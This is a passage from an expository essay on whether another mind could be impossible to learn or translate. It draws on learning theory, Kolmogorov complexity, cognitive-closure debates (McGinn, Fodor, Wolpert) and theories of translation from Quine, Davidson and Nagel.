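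A friendly maker could end the explorers' difficulty by telling them the key. The explorers could check the key in a few minutes by using it to predict the lamp at twenty new settings. A wrong key would usually do no better than chance, which would get all twenty right about once in a million tries. Unlike Alice, who had to decide whether the humans who took her aside were sincere, the explorers would not have to judge the maker's sincerity.

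Valiant would not call this learning, because he used the word only for skills a machine acquires without explicit programming. But he also described a kind of help between learning and programming. A good teacher can identify the simpler concepts that make up a difficult one, name them, and teach them in order, so that the learner can manage each step. A mind that wanted to be understood might be able to do this for a student, but it would first need to know its own intermediate concepts.

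A learner can also make her task harder by insisting that her answer take the same form as the source. Some rules are satisfied when any one of three sets of conditions holds. For example, a club might admit anyone who has a ticket and a passport, anyone who is on the guest list and arrives before nine, and anyone who works there. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David report that, on a standard assumption, no fast method can always find a rule of this form that fits the examples. A fast method does exist if the learner may use a larger class of rules. She treats every combination of three conditions as a single new condition, then crosses out those that the examples break. This takes many more examples, since with n basic conditions the bound grows with n³ rather than n. The resulting list of requirements is long, and it predicts admissions well but does not show that the club has three ways in.

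Armstrong's weak hypothesis is weak because it claims less than the strong one, but "weak" has a separate meaning in learning theory. There, a class of rules is weakly learnable if some fast learner can do slightly better than guessing on it, and strongly learnable if some fast learner can make its error arbitrarily small. Schapire's *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990) proved that every weakly learnable class is also strongly learnable.

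His method uses a mediocre learner three times. The learner first finds a rule from ordinary examples. It then gets a selection of examples on which that rule is right only half the time, so it has to find something new. Finally, it finds a third rule from examples on which the first two disagree. The majority vote of the three rules decides each new case. If each rule has an error of a on the examples it was trained for, the error of the vote is at most 3a² − 2a³. An error of 45% falls only to about 42.5%, but the procedure can be applied to its own results, and after seven rounds the error is below 2%.

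Schapire points out that the theorem has a consequence for classes of rules on which no fast learner can become very accurate. On such a class, every fast learner fails to do even slightly better than guessing for at least one way of selecting the examples. A learner may still make some progress when the examples are selected in one fixed way, and then stop improving, as Kearns and Valiant proved for one class of rules. Someone who studied aliens would see only the situations that arose in their lives, so she too might make early progress and then get stuck.

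### Proving that there is no pattern

The keyed box's lamp follows a pattern, though after a month the explorers might decide that it follows none. A short program and 128 bits are enough to generate the complete table of the lamp's behaviour, so the table has a very low Kolmogorov complexity. A table of 2¹²⁸ real coin tosses would almost certainly be about as complex as a table of that size can be. The explorers could not tell which of the two tables the lamp was following.

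Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. This amount matters little for long strings.

A counting argument proves that most strings are complex. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Shortening one of them by more than 10 bits requires a program of at most n − 11 bits. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ such programs, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

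It is generally impossible to prove that a particular string is one of the complex majority, as Gregory Chaitin showed in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974). A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, such as those used to derive ordinary mathematics. For every formal system that proves no falsehoods about complexity, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove any particular string to have complexity greater than L.

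Suppose that for any L, however large, the system could prove that some particular string has a complexity greater than L. Then someone could write a program that goes through every possible proof in order, stops at the first proof of this kind, and prints the string it concerns. The program would contain the rules of the system, which have a fixed length, and the number L, which takes only about log₂ L bits. If L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits, yet it prints a string that, according to the proof, no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the system has no such proof when L is large enough.

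L only has to be a little larger than the program that searches through the proofs. For the usual axioms of mathematics, that program would be tiny compared with an hour of recorded sound. A stronger system would still have an L, though it might be larger.

No one can expect to prove that a long recording has no pattern, at least if "pattern" means any shorter description. A researcher can report that she tried certain tests and found nothing, or, if she knows the source was a fair coin, that a pattern is very improbable. She can also prove narrower claims. For example, she could show that no program of under 30 bits prints the recording within a million steps by running all the billion or so candidates for that long. Proving that a recording does have a pattern is easier, because she only has to produce one.

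For the weak hypothesis, this means that a long record of failure can never rule out a short explanation that nobody has found. Even if someone could establish that data had high complexity, people might still be able to understand it. The results of a million coin tosses are almost certainly complex, but a learner who knows that the coin is fair has nothing else useful to learn about it.

Sometimes mathematicians cannot settle whether a class of sources is learnable. In *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, Reyzin explains a 2019 result by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who studied a task similar to choosing advertisements for a website's most frequent visitors without knowing in advance who will visit. For one family of functions, a learner can succeed if and only if the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is true. The standard axioms of mathematics neither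 prove nor refute that hypothesis. Reyzin cautions that this model of learning is new and might have no practical importance, and notes that the same problem does not arise in PAC learning.

### Identifying a language and speaking it

The explorers' difficulty with the keyed box was time. In *Language Identification in the Limit*, E. Mark Gold (1967) studied a learner with unlimited time. She knows a list of possible languages and hears sentences from one of them, with every sentence of that language eventually appearing. After each sentence she guesses which language it is. She succeeds if she eventually guesses correctly and never changes her guess again.

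Suppose the sentences are whole numbers. One possible language contains every whole number, including the negative ones. Each of the other languages has a lowest number, which can be 0, −1, −2 or any number further down, and contains every whole number from there upwards. Suppose the learner has heard many numbers, and the lowest was −7. The lowest number in the language might be −7 or something lower, or the language might have no lowest number.

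A speaker can prevent the learner from ever settling on the right language. He starts with the language whose lowest sentence is 0 and continues until she guesses it. If she never does, she has failed on that language. Once she does, he says −1 and continues with the language whose lowest sentence is −1 until she guesses that one. If he can keep doing this, he eventually says every whole number, so he has been speaking the language with no lowest sentence, but she has changed her guess infinitely often. Gold proved that the same happens with any list of languages that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one.

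This failure is closer to the strong hypothesis than to the weak one, because infinite time does not help. Correction would help, because if someone could tell the learner which numbers are not sentences, such as −8, she could guess that the language has no lowest sentence until she heard of a number that it excludes, and then work out which sentence is lowest. Gold showed that learners can identify far more languages when they are told which strings are not sentences.

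Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, gave the learner an easier goal than naming the language. She has to reach a point after which everything she says is a correct sentence that she has not yet heard. They proved that she can do this for any list of infinite languages, even an infinite list. In the example, she can simply say a positive number higher than any she has heard, since that is a sentence in every language on the list.

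She would then speak faultlessly without ever knowing which language she was speaking. She might also say very little of what could be said in it, because this method never produces a negative number. Neither theorem deals with meaning, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sets no limit on how long she must listen before she gets every sentence right. But it gives another reason to be cautious about judging understanding by performance, because an alien who spoke perfect English might have learned which sentences humans accept without learning anything about what humans mean by them.

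### Translating without a dictionary

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the three who built the pseudorandom function, later co-wrote a much more hopeful paper, *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Gruber, Kalai and Paradise, 2023). The four asked whether a learner could translate a language from recordings alone, with no examples of correct translations. They did not assume that its speakers talk about the same subjects as humans, or that its grammar resembles that of a human language.

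The learner begins with a set of candidate translators, each of which turns any message into English. She also has a good sense of what people might plausibly say in English. She runs the recordings through each candidate and keeps the one whose output is most plausible.

A simple language can be harder to translate in this way than a rich one, because a wrong translation of a rich language has more opportunities to produce nonsense. Suppose an animal has only two calls, one for eagles and one for snakes. If a translator swaps them, "eagle" and "snake" are still sensible things to say, and a learner who had only the recordings could listen for years without discovering the mistake. If the animal instead told long stories about eagles and snakes, the same swap would soon produce snakes that swoop down from the sky and eagles that shed their skins, which would expose the mistake.

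The reasoning behind the PAC bound gives a rough estimate of how many recorded messages this would take. Suppose every wrong translator turns each message into nonsense with probability α, independently of the others. A wrong translator then gets through m messages undetected with probability (1 − α)ᵐ, so about (1/α)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) messages are enough to eliminate every wrong translator among N candidates with probability at least 1 − δ. As the language becomes richer, α rises and the learner needs fewer messages. This is a simplification, but Goldwasser and her colleagues proved bounds for two stylised models of language and tested them on artificial data. In both models, translation errors become rarer as the language becomes more complex and as its speakers have more in common with speakers of the target language.

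The result depends on several assumptions.

- A correct translation exists, and it usually sounds plausible to someone who knows the target language.
- The correct translator is among the candidates, and there are not too many of them.
- Wrong translators produce nonsense often enough, and in sufficiently unrelated ways, for the learner to catch them.
- The learner has as much computing power as she needs. The bounds are on the number of recordings, and do not limit the time it takes to search through the candidates.

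The theory doesn't rule out that a translator could have enough data but not enough time, like the explorers with the keyed box. The assumption about plausibility is a larger problem for Armstrong's question. aAlice misinterpreted human speech because she chose the interpretation that was most plausible by her own species' standards. The theory is most promising for speakers who share some common ground with humans, as whales presumably do. It gives much less reason for confidence about aliens who might say things that no human would think of saying.

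### Minds that nobody designed to be hard

An unlearnable class of sources may contain many that are easy to learn. A proof of hardness shows that no single fast method works for every source in the class. It can't show that a particular source is beyond every method, because for any one function there is a program with the right answer built in. For the keyed box, that program contains the right key. Someone who studies an alien species only needs a method that works for that species.

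The hard cases are also unusual. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, note that proofs based on cryptography start from a learning problem that is usually artificial and then try to connect it to a natural one. They also point out that cryptographers have a harder task, because a good code has to defeat every attacker, whereas to show that a class is unlearnable, one only needs to find, for each learning method, some problem on which it fails. At the time, theorists knew of no fast way to learn lists of alternative conditions, like the club's admission policy but with any number of alternatives. Proofs based on cryptography could rule out fast learning only for more elaborate rules. Daniely and colleagues needed a new and fairly strong assumption to argue that these lists of conditions were hard too.

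Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2026) make the same kind of contrast with physical systems. According to the University of Cambridge, they designed mathematical systems specifically to defeat any learning method. For some problems, even infinite data would leave a learner with no better than a 50/50 chance. They also applied their own method to over forty years of data on Arctic sea ice, which is complicated but was not designed to defeat learning. Using an ordinary laptop, they found hidden patterns in the ice's decline and made better predictions than leading AI models.

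Nobody designed evolved minds to be hard to learn either. Evolution and most training of artificial systems work by trial and error, and both tend to depend on small changes that bring small improvements. Cryptographers, by contrast, want even the smallest change to a key to change the results completely. This gives some reason to expect that evolved and trained minds are more like the box that the explorers could solve one switch at a time. It is not a proof, and evolution sometimes rewards unpredictability. An animal that dodges at random is harder to catch, and a species might benefit from signals that its rivals could not learn to imitate. A mind could also be hard to learn simply because it has a great many parts that all affect one another. The proofs show that a source can be small, orderly and open to any number of questions and still, in all likelihood, be impossible for any learner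 to learn in reasonable time, but they don't show how common such sources are among minds.

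## Whether human biology limits what humans can understand

The explorers who couldn't find the key to the alien box still understood the box's design and what sort of thing a key was. A learner might instead fail because her mind cannot form the ideas that the right answer contains.

The philosopher Colin McGinn called this condition cognitive closure. In a 1989 paper that the website Information Philosopher quotes, he writes that a type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of it. A dog, for example, is closed to prime numbers. If humans are closed to an alien's way of thinking, the strong unlearnability hypothesis is true of that alien, because humans could not understand it even with infinite time.

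### Minds with a built-in structure

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, thought every mind must have limits of this kind. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) sets out Fodor's argument in four steps.

1. Human minds have a built-in structure. Things without one, such as bricks, don't have beliefs and can't learn.
2. A built-in structure restricts what a mind can believe.
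3. A mind with restricted beliefs cannot form some true and important beliefs.
4. Humans therefore cannot form some true and important beliefs.

Fodor also held that people are born with all their basic concepts and can only combine them. He saw no guarantee that the concepts needed for a true science were among them.

The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion. He thinks that science depends on an inborn "science-forming faculty", which, like other biological systems, has scope and limits. He compares it to the inborn grammar that, in his view, lets children learn human languages but not every possible language. Alien scientists with a different faculty might have true theories that humans could never understand. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they can't. Heredity was a problem, because biologists discovered how DNA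 works. Neither he nor Fodor claims to know exactly which questions humans can't answer.

Vlerick rejects the third step, arguing that a limit on how people represent the world need not limit which parts of it they can represent. For example, a chess player calls one square f3. Another creature might find the same square by taking the lower right quarter of the board, then the upper left quarter of that, then the lower right square of what remains. Even if neither could think in the other's way, both could identify every square.

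Vlerick accepts that there may be things humans cannot understand, and that alien scientists might describe the world in ways we could never grasp. He denies only that the first claim follows from the fact that we have a biological structure.

Vlerick's distinction between a description and its object is more reassuring about physics than about minds. A physicist with a good theory of the atom does not need the aliens' theory. But someone who studies alien minds wants to know how the aliens think, so she has to describe their way of describing things. She might manage this from the outside, as the chess player could write down a rule for converting f3 into quarters. Vlerick's argument does not show that such a rule always exists or that she could find it.

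### McGinn's argument from unsolved problems

McGinn starts from questions that philosophers have failed to answer for centuries, such as how brains produce consciousness and whether people have free will. He believes consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation, which may not even be complicated. In Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery Mysterianism*, he argues that language is objectively the harder problem, since it seems to need a more complex brain than consciousness does, but that humans find consciousness harder because of the kind of mind they have.

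- Humans can understand something only by breaking it down into simple elements and finding the laws by which those elements combine.
- Some aspects of the world, including the way consciousness arises from the brain, cannot be represented like this.
- Humans therefore cannot understand those aspects of the world.

McGinn supports the first premise with examples. Physicists explain objects by their particles, and linguists explain sentences by words and rules of grammar. Vlerick replies that economics, epidemiology and climate science, which rely heavily on statistics, do not seem to fit this pattern. He also objects that McGinn would have to know about every thinking tool people might ever invent.

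The evidence for the second premise is mostly that the problem still seems baffling. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that treating this as evidence confuses two meanings of "understand". People can have a true theory without finding it intuitive. Quantum mechanics may be an example, since physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions but struggle to imagine a particle being in two places at once. People can also find a false theory intuitive, as astronomers once did with the theory that the sun goes round the earth.

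A four-dimensional cube is another example. Anyone can count its corners, even though nobody can picture it. Moving a square through a third dimension gives a cube, which has the four corners of the square at the start and four more at the end. Moving a cube through a fourth dimension doubles its eight corners to sixteen in the same way.

Vlerick and Boudry also suggest that philosophers may have posed the problem of consciousness badly. If there is no immortal soul, for example, nobody will be able to explain how it enters the body, and that failure won't be evidence about the limits of the human mind.

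The distinction between having a theory and finding it intuitive matters in studying aliens. Suppose a researcher could state in equations what an alien wanted, and could use them to predict correctly which of its mistakes it would thank her for correcting. She could then help the alien even if she couldn't imagine wanting the same things. Someone who agrees with the philosopher Thomas Nagel that there is something it is like to be another creature might say she had still missed part of the alien's mind. But she would know enough to help it without manipulating it, which was Armstrong's purpose.

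### The cost of intelligence

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, offers an evolutionary reason to expect closure. Very few species have ever been good at abstract reasoning. He thinks the simplest explanation is that abstract intelligence usually lowers an animal's fitness overall, since brains use a great deal of energy for their weight. He also considers whether such a complicated ability takes a billion years to evolve, but eyes and immune systems are complicated too, and they are common.

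If so, natural selection should have given humans barely enough intelligence to survive as social omnivores in African forests and savannas. Wolpert concludes that if a complete science requires a mental ability that neither helped our ancestors survive nor was a side effect of one that did, we would not have that ability.

This conclusion assumes that such an ability exists, which people who deny closure would dispute. The argument also seems to underestimate humans, who developed quantum mechanics even though nobody on the savanna needed it. Wolpert recognises this difficulty and suggests that humans used their intelligence to make tools, which extended their intelligence and helped them make better tools. Given this possibility, we can't conclude that we lack an ability just because it was useless to our ancestors.

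Others draw the opposite conclusion from how much energy brains use. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, mention the argument that organs needing so much energy would not have evolved unless they made the world intelligible. But making sense of food, predators and other people could be enough to justify the energy a brain uses, even if it could understand nothing else.

Wolpert adds that the range of mental abilities among all species has grown over evolutionary history, so future organisms will probably have abilities that no species has now. However, lacking an ability is different from being unable to understand it. For example, humans know how bats find moths in the dark by listening for echoes, even though humans can't do it themselves.

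### Laplace's rule and other species

Wolpert also argues statistically that humans very probably lack some concept that a complete science needs. Every other species we can judge lacks such a concept, because none of its members can understand certain parts of human science. He extends this pattern to humans using "an admittedly crude" form of reasoning based on Laplace's rule of succession.

Laplace's rule estimates the chance that a run of identical results will continue. Let p be the unknown proportion of species with a gap in their concepts, and treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first. After n species have all turned out to have a gap, the weight on each value of p is proportional to pⁿ. The probability that the next species has one is then

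∫pⁿ⁺¹dp ÷ ∫pⁿdp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

| Independent cases, all with a gap | Probability that the next case has a gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 11/12 |
| 1,000 | About 99.9% |
| 1 billion | All but about one in a billion |

Wolpert counts the billions of species that have ever lived, but they are not billions of independent trials. Chimpanzees and gorillas inherited similar brains from a common ancestor, so finding that gorillas can't do algebra adds little once we know that chimpanzees can't. Nobody knows how many independent cases there are. This objection alone does not refute his argument, because even ten independent cases would make a gap in human understanding more than 90% likely.

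A more serious objection is that the rule applies only if we know nothing that distinguishes the next case from the earlier ones. By the same calculation, humans almost certainly could not do long division, since no other species can. Humans have language and writing, which let each generation start from what the last one learned. Wolpert himself argues that human science is unique on Earth, citing how much people have transformed the planet. If other species are not comparable to humans, n is 0 and the rule gives a probability of one half, which reflects only the starting assumption.

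The test also cannot reveal gaps in human understanding. Wolpert knows that other species have gaps because humans have concepts those species lack, so each case he counts is also evidence that humans are different. The failure of other species to grasp these concepts is therefore very weak evidence about whether humans face a further limit.

None of this shows that humans have every concept they need. Someone could reasonably think it unlikely that any species meets such a demanding standard, but she would think so before counting any species, so the count is not her reason.

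### Finite strings of symbols

Wolpert's third argument concerns the form of human mathematics. Every proof mathematicians have written is a finite series of statements, each a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human language has the same form. Wolpert finds it suspicious that a tool people developed for talking to one another should also suit all of reality. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might likewise conclude that scent trails suited all of reality. He is also suspicious of category theory, which describes nearly all of mathematics in terms of objects and the relations between them, because its simplicity might reflect the minds of mathematicians more than the nature of mathematics.

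The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others give more weight to language. They point to recursion, which lets a speaker form infinitely many sentences from a finite vocabulary by putting one sentence inside another, as in "she thinks that he knows that they left".

This infinity is smaller than some others. Someone could in principle list every possible text in order of length, but Georg Cantor proved that no list can include all the real numbers. Most real numbers therefore have no text that describes them individually. Mathematicians can still prove things about all of them at once, and have studied logics with infinitely long sentences. Wolpert replies that they do so in finite texts, which only refer to things outside human thought. Whether this counts as understanding is much the same question as whether a mathematician understands a four-dimensional cube she cannot picture.

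The limit on strings matters less for studying a particular alien. Any record of its behaviour that a learner could collect would be finite. If a computer could simulate its brain, a finite program would describe how it worked. The argument would rule out an explanation only if the alien's mind worked in a way that no program could reproduce. Wolpert raises this possibility for reality in general, but gives no specific reason to expect it of minds.

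### Tools and other people

McGinn compared thinking to movement. People walk easily and swim with practice, he wrote, but flying "shouldn't even be attempted". Vlerick replies that people fly in aeroplanes. He thinks those who argue for closure consider only the unaided mind, when they should also consider what people can do with tools and one another's help.

Tools can sometimes make up for a missing sense or concept. A colour-blind man can learn which things are red by asking his wife, and a chemist who cannot sense acidity can use litmus paper. Neither gains the missing experience, but both can identify something their own senses could not detect. Writing also extends memory, and computers carry out deductions too long for anyone to hold in mind.

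Tools may also change how people think. Immanuel Kant believed that humans had to think of space and time as absolute. Einstein used mathematics to replace that picture. Boudry and colleagues make the same point with a story about alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors see that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has changed little since then.

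Wolpert doubts that tools have given people any wholly new kind of mental ability, and thinks they may have only enlarged the abilities people already had. This is hard to test without an agreed list of the kinds of mental ability. Einstein's theory was new, but he expressed it in equations and sentences, so people could cite it as evidence for or against Wolpert's view.

A community can know more than any of its members. Boudry and colleagues point out that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists collectively do. Dennett calls this distributed comprehension, and thinks it is a prejudice to suppose that only individuals understand things. His view is most convincing for prediction and explanation. One team can study an alien's memory while another studies its senses, and the two can combine their results in a model. In a conversation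 with the alien, though, somebody has to decide whether it really agreed or was being polite, and the relevant knowledge might be spread among a thousand specialists. The community would need a way to bring that knowledge together in time to use it.

The arguments for a limit therefore have different force for different learners.

| Argument | Unaided individual | Individual with tools | Scientific community |
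|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor and Chomsky: inborn structure restricts thought | Plausible | Uncertain, because instruments and notation can make up for some missing concepts | Uncertain, because members can also rely on one another's expertise |
| McGinn: people understand only by combining elements | Plausible as a claim about intuition | Needs a claim about every future tool | Needs a claim about every future tool and way of sharing work |
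| Wolpert: selection supplies little intelligence | Fairly strong | Weak, because tools can outrun selection | Weak, because culture accumulates |
| Wolpert: all other species have gaps | Weak, because humans are known to differ | Weaker, because no other species has writing or mathematics | Weaker, because no other species has science |
| Wolpert: mathematics uses finite strings | Applies | Applies if the tools use finite strings too | Applies if members communicate in finite strings |

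Boudry and colleagues think anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination of tools would help. Nobody has shown this for consciousness. They also object that McGinn would need to know a lot about consciousness to be sure humans can't understand it. Dennett similarly argues that stating a supposedly unanswerable question is the first step towards answering it.

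The keyed box shows that these replies do not always work. The explorers can state their question exactly, and they have good reason to think that no combination of tools would find the key in a reasonable time. But their reason comes from detailed knowledge of the box's design, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how consciousness arises or how an alien thinks.

### Limits of memory and time

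The physicist David Deutsch goes further than most critics of closure by claiming that humans can understand anything that can be explained. Boudry and colleagues suggest a more cautious version of this idea. Other animals might be like adding machines, which can do only a few kinds of calculation, while humans with their tools and culture might be like universal computers, which can run any program given enough memory and time.

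If the comparison is right, a shortage of memory is a limit of degree rather than kind. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but a patient child could do it with pencil and paper, as a hundred small multiplications and some addition. Experiments suggest that people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, but they can follow an argument of any length if each step is small enough and they can write down the results.

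However, someone can follow every step of a process without understanding the whole. A person who simulated an alien's brain by hand might still not know what the alien wanted. Deutsch's claim requires both that people can run any program and that everything explainable has an explanation they can understand.

Even if Deutsch is right, his claim counts only against the strong hypothesis. Understanding an alien, like finding the key to the box, could be possible in principle and still take far too long.

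Armstrong gave no figure for a reasonable time, but Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, suggests a limit of 120 years for an individual, a generous estimate of a human lifetime. If an estimate of how fast a person can process what a task requires implies that learning it would take longer, no human can learn the task, even if a computer could do it in seconds.

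Yampolskiy also quotes an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts the million or so fibres running from a baby's eye to its brain and reconnects them in a random order. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. This prediction is untested but plausible, because the visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points. A computer would probably do better. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similarly bright, so it could group the fibres by checking which ones tended to be active at the same time. There are vastly more ways to arrange a million fibres than there are 128-bit keys, but each correct pairing would help the computer find the next. A person with the right tools could therefore make sense of the scrambled signals even if an unaided brain could not.

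A community can work for much longer than one person, but extra people help only if they can divide the work. Suppose that understanding an alien mind took 10 million hours of study. At 2,000 hours a year, one researcher would need 5,000 years. A thousand researchers could finish in five years if they could divide the work perfectly. If each hour's work depended on the result of the hour before, only one of them could work at a time, and even in round-the-clock shifts they would take more than 1,100 years. Each newcomer would also have to learn enough of the earlier work to continue it, and if that took a whole career, progress would stop unless somebody found a shorter way to explain it.

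Boudry and colleagues expect any limit on human knowledge to feel more like a swamp than a wall. Progress would become slower and more expensive, but it would never have to stop. They offer this as a reason for optimism, and it is a good reply to McGinn, whose argument requires an absolute limit. But the weak unlearnability hypothesis requires only that progress be slow enough to keep a well-equipped community from reaching understanding in a reasonable time.

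## Whether another mind's thoughts could be impossible to translate

If aliens talk, the people who study them will have to translate what they say. Some philosophers think a translator could never establish what another speaker means. Others think that anything nobody could translate would not be a language.

### Two manuals for one language

The American philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". She writes down "rabbit". To test her guess, she says "Gavagai?" on various occasions, and people agree whenever a rabbit is in view.

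But "gavagai" might instead mean "attached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit, there are also parts attached to it. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. The answer should be yes if the word means "rabbit" and no if it means "attached rabbit part". However, she has also had to guess which local expression means "the same as". If that expression means "part of the same animal as", the answer will be yes even if a gavagai is only a part.

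Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say, or would say, and still disagree about what their words mean. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. In his view, there was no further fact about which manual was right. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has a similar form, with goals and planners in place of manuals.

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, objected in 1975 that it is hard to make strange translation manuals fit how people combine words. Suppose people say "white gavagai" only when a rabbit is white all over. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", they should also say it of a brown rabbit with one white foot, because that rabbit has a white part. A defender could retranslate "white" as "part of a white animal", but each repair makes the manual more complicated.

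Quine's rabbit example gives little support to the weak unlearnability hypothesis, because both translation manuals work. A linguist who is told that there is a gavagai among the lettuces will look for a rabbit whichever manual she uses. The alien in the lamp room was a worse problem, since one account of its behaviour implied that it wanted the dark and another that it wanted the light. Quine also thought that indeterminacy affects neighbours who speak the same language, and they still manage to communicate. To threaten Alice's attempt to help an alien, rival manuals would have to disagree about something like consent or harm, which Quine's argument allows but his example doesn't show.

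### Davidson's argument

The philosopher Donald Davidson built on Quine's account of translation but used it to argue against the idea that some minds cannot understand one another. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he criticises the view that different peoples organise experience with different systems of concepts, so that the thoughts of one people may have no counterpart in another's. He assumes that two peoples have different systems only if nobody can translate between their languages, then argues that the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense.

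1. We would need a reason to call the strange activity a language. Speakers have many precise beliefs and intentions, and it seems unlikely that we could attribute these to a creature without translating its words.
2. An intermediary wouldn't help. Suppose we understand Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us that he can translate Plutonian, which we can't. We would have to know that he really was translating, and we might begin to doubt our own translation of Saturnian.
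3. Perhaps Plutonian counts as a language because it organises the world or experience. But people organise a cupboard by arranging the things in it. A language that organised experience would have to pick out things such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, and would then be very like ours.
4. Perhaps it counts because it fits the evidence. But a theory that fits all the evidence there could ever be is just a true theory. An alien system of concepts would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
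5. We don't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for German, stated in English, to imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other German sentence. The second half of each statement translates the first. Davidson concludes that we can make no sense of a language that is largely true but that we could not translate.

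Davidson then considers languages that we could translate only in part. A speaker accepts a sentence as true because of what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. We could work out a stranger's meaning from his beliefs, or his beliefs from his meaning, but at first we know neither. Davidson argues that we can begin only by assuming that the stranger agrees with us about most things. We then match each of his sentences with the circumstances in which he accepts it, and adjust the results to allow for mistakes that we can explain.

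This is the principle of charity. Davidson considers it a requirement rather than a kindness, because if we want to understand other people at all, "we must count them right in most matters". For example, a ketch sails by, and a friend with good eyesight calls it a "yawl". The two kinds of boat differ in the position of the smaller mast, which he can see clearly. He probably uses the word differently from us, so we reinterpret the word instead of concluding that he is mistaken about the boat.

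Disagreement therefore makes sense only against a background of agreement. Davidson adds that when others think differently, no evidence can force us to say they have different concepts rather than different opinions. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from our own.

Davidson's first step is questionable. Suppose two groups of aliens exchange radio signals, then each builds half of a machine, and the halves fit together perfectly. We would have good evidence that the signals carried instructions, even if we couldn't translate any of them. Davidson might reply that we had already interpreted the aliens a little, since we took them to be building something together. Translation would then have failed only partially, but that could still leave us unable to tell what the machine is for.

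Even if Davidson is right, he has ruled out only a total failure of translation, not a very slow success. Linguists might translate what the aliens say about rocks and weather within a year but need ten thousand years for the rest, in which case the weak hypothesis would be true of most of the language.

Charity also wouldn't have helped aAlice, the alien in Armstrong's story. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true, but aAlice couldn't identify those sentences because she took humans to be sincere in public and merely polite in private. She could have interpreted everything people shouted in public as charitably as Davidson asks and still have misunderstood them.

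### Translation without understanding

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson with an analogy. People whose mental age never passed nine could never understand some of the mathematics and science that other adults understand. Beings might exist who are as far above us as we are above those people, and they might understand things that we never could. If someone with a permanent mental age of nine suspected that some truths were beyond everyone like him, he would be right, even if a friend told him that the idea made no sense.

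Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that this only explains why the idea of truths beyond us is attractive. Davidson rejected that idea for a reason based on Tarski's work, and Nagel doesn't discuss that reason. Edward also thinks that Davidson could accept the example of the nine-year-olds. In Edward's own example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The adults explain how the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows every word they use but can't follow the explanation, and tests suggest that he never will. Superior beings might likewise say things that can be translated into English word for word but that no English speaker could understand.

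This defence of Davidson implies that Alice could have a complete and accurate translation of what an alien said and still not know what the alien was talking about.

The philosopher Matti Eklund suggests that some alien languages might have no nouns or predicates, but other kinds of expression suited to parts of reality that human languages cannot properly display. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, doubts that any language could be alien in this way. Richardson argues that if angels use the word "flurg", an English speaker can stipulate that a new English word refers to whatever "flurg" refers to, if it refers to anything. Eklund replies that the new word would not represent the thing the way the angels do. Richardson answers that English speakers could also build expressions whose parts match those of the angels' expressions.

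Richardson thinks the real difference would be in the listener. A listener understands a remark directly if hearing it is enough to make her think the thought it expresses. She understands it indirectly if she knows that it has a certain meaning, as a tourist might work through a sentence with a phrasebook. On his account, a language is alien if understanding all of it directly takes mental resources that people don't use for human languages. Humans could still understand it indirectly.

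A learner who understood an alien's meanings only indirectly might still be able to help it, if she knew those meanings in detail. If she only stipulates that a word means whatever the angels mean by "flurg", she has a word but knows nothing about flurgs, so she couldn't say whether an angel would want more or fewer of them.

In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber (2016) distinguishes facts that we couldn't represent even with unlimited time and memory from facts that are merely too long. This closely matches the distinction between the two unlearnability hypotheses. His example of a fact that is merely too long is the distance between every two grains of sand on Earth. There are about 10²⁴ grains, so there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances. Anyone can state one of them, but listing them all at one a second would take about 10³⁰ times the age of the universe.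 Hofweber sets such facts aside because they reveal no limit on the kinds of thing we can think. But they matter for the weak hypothesis, which would be true if an account of an alien mind were simply too long.

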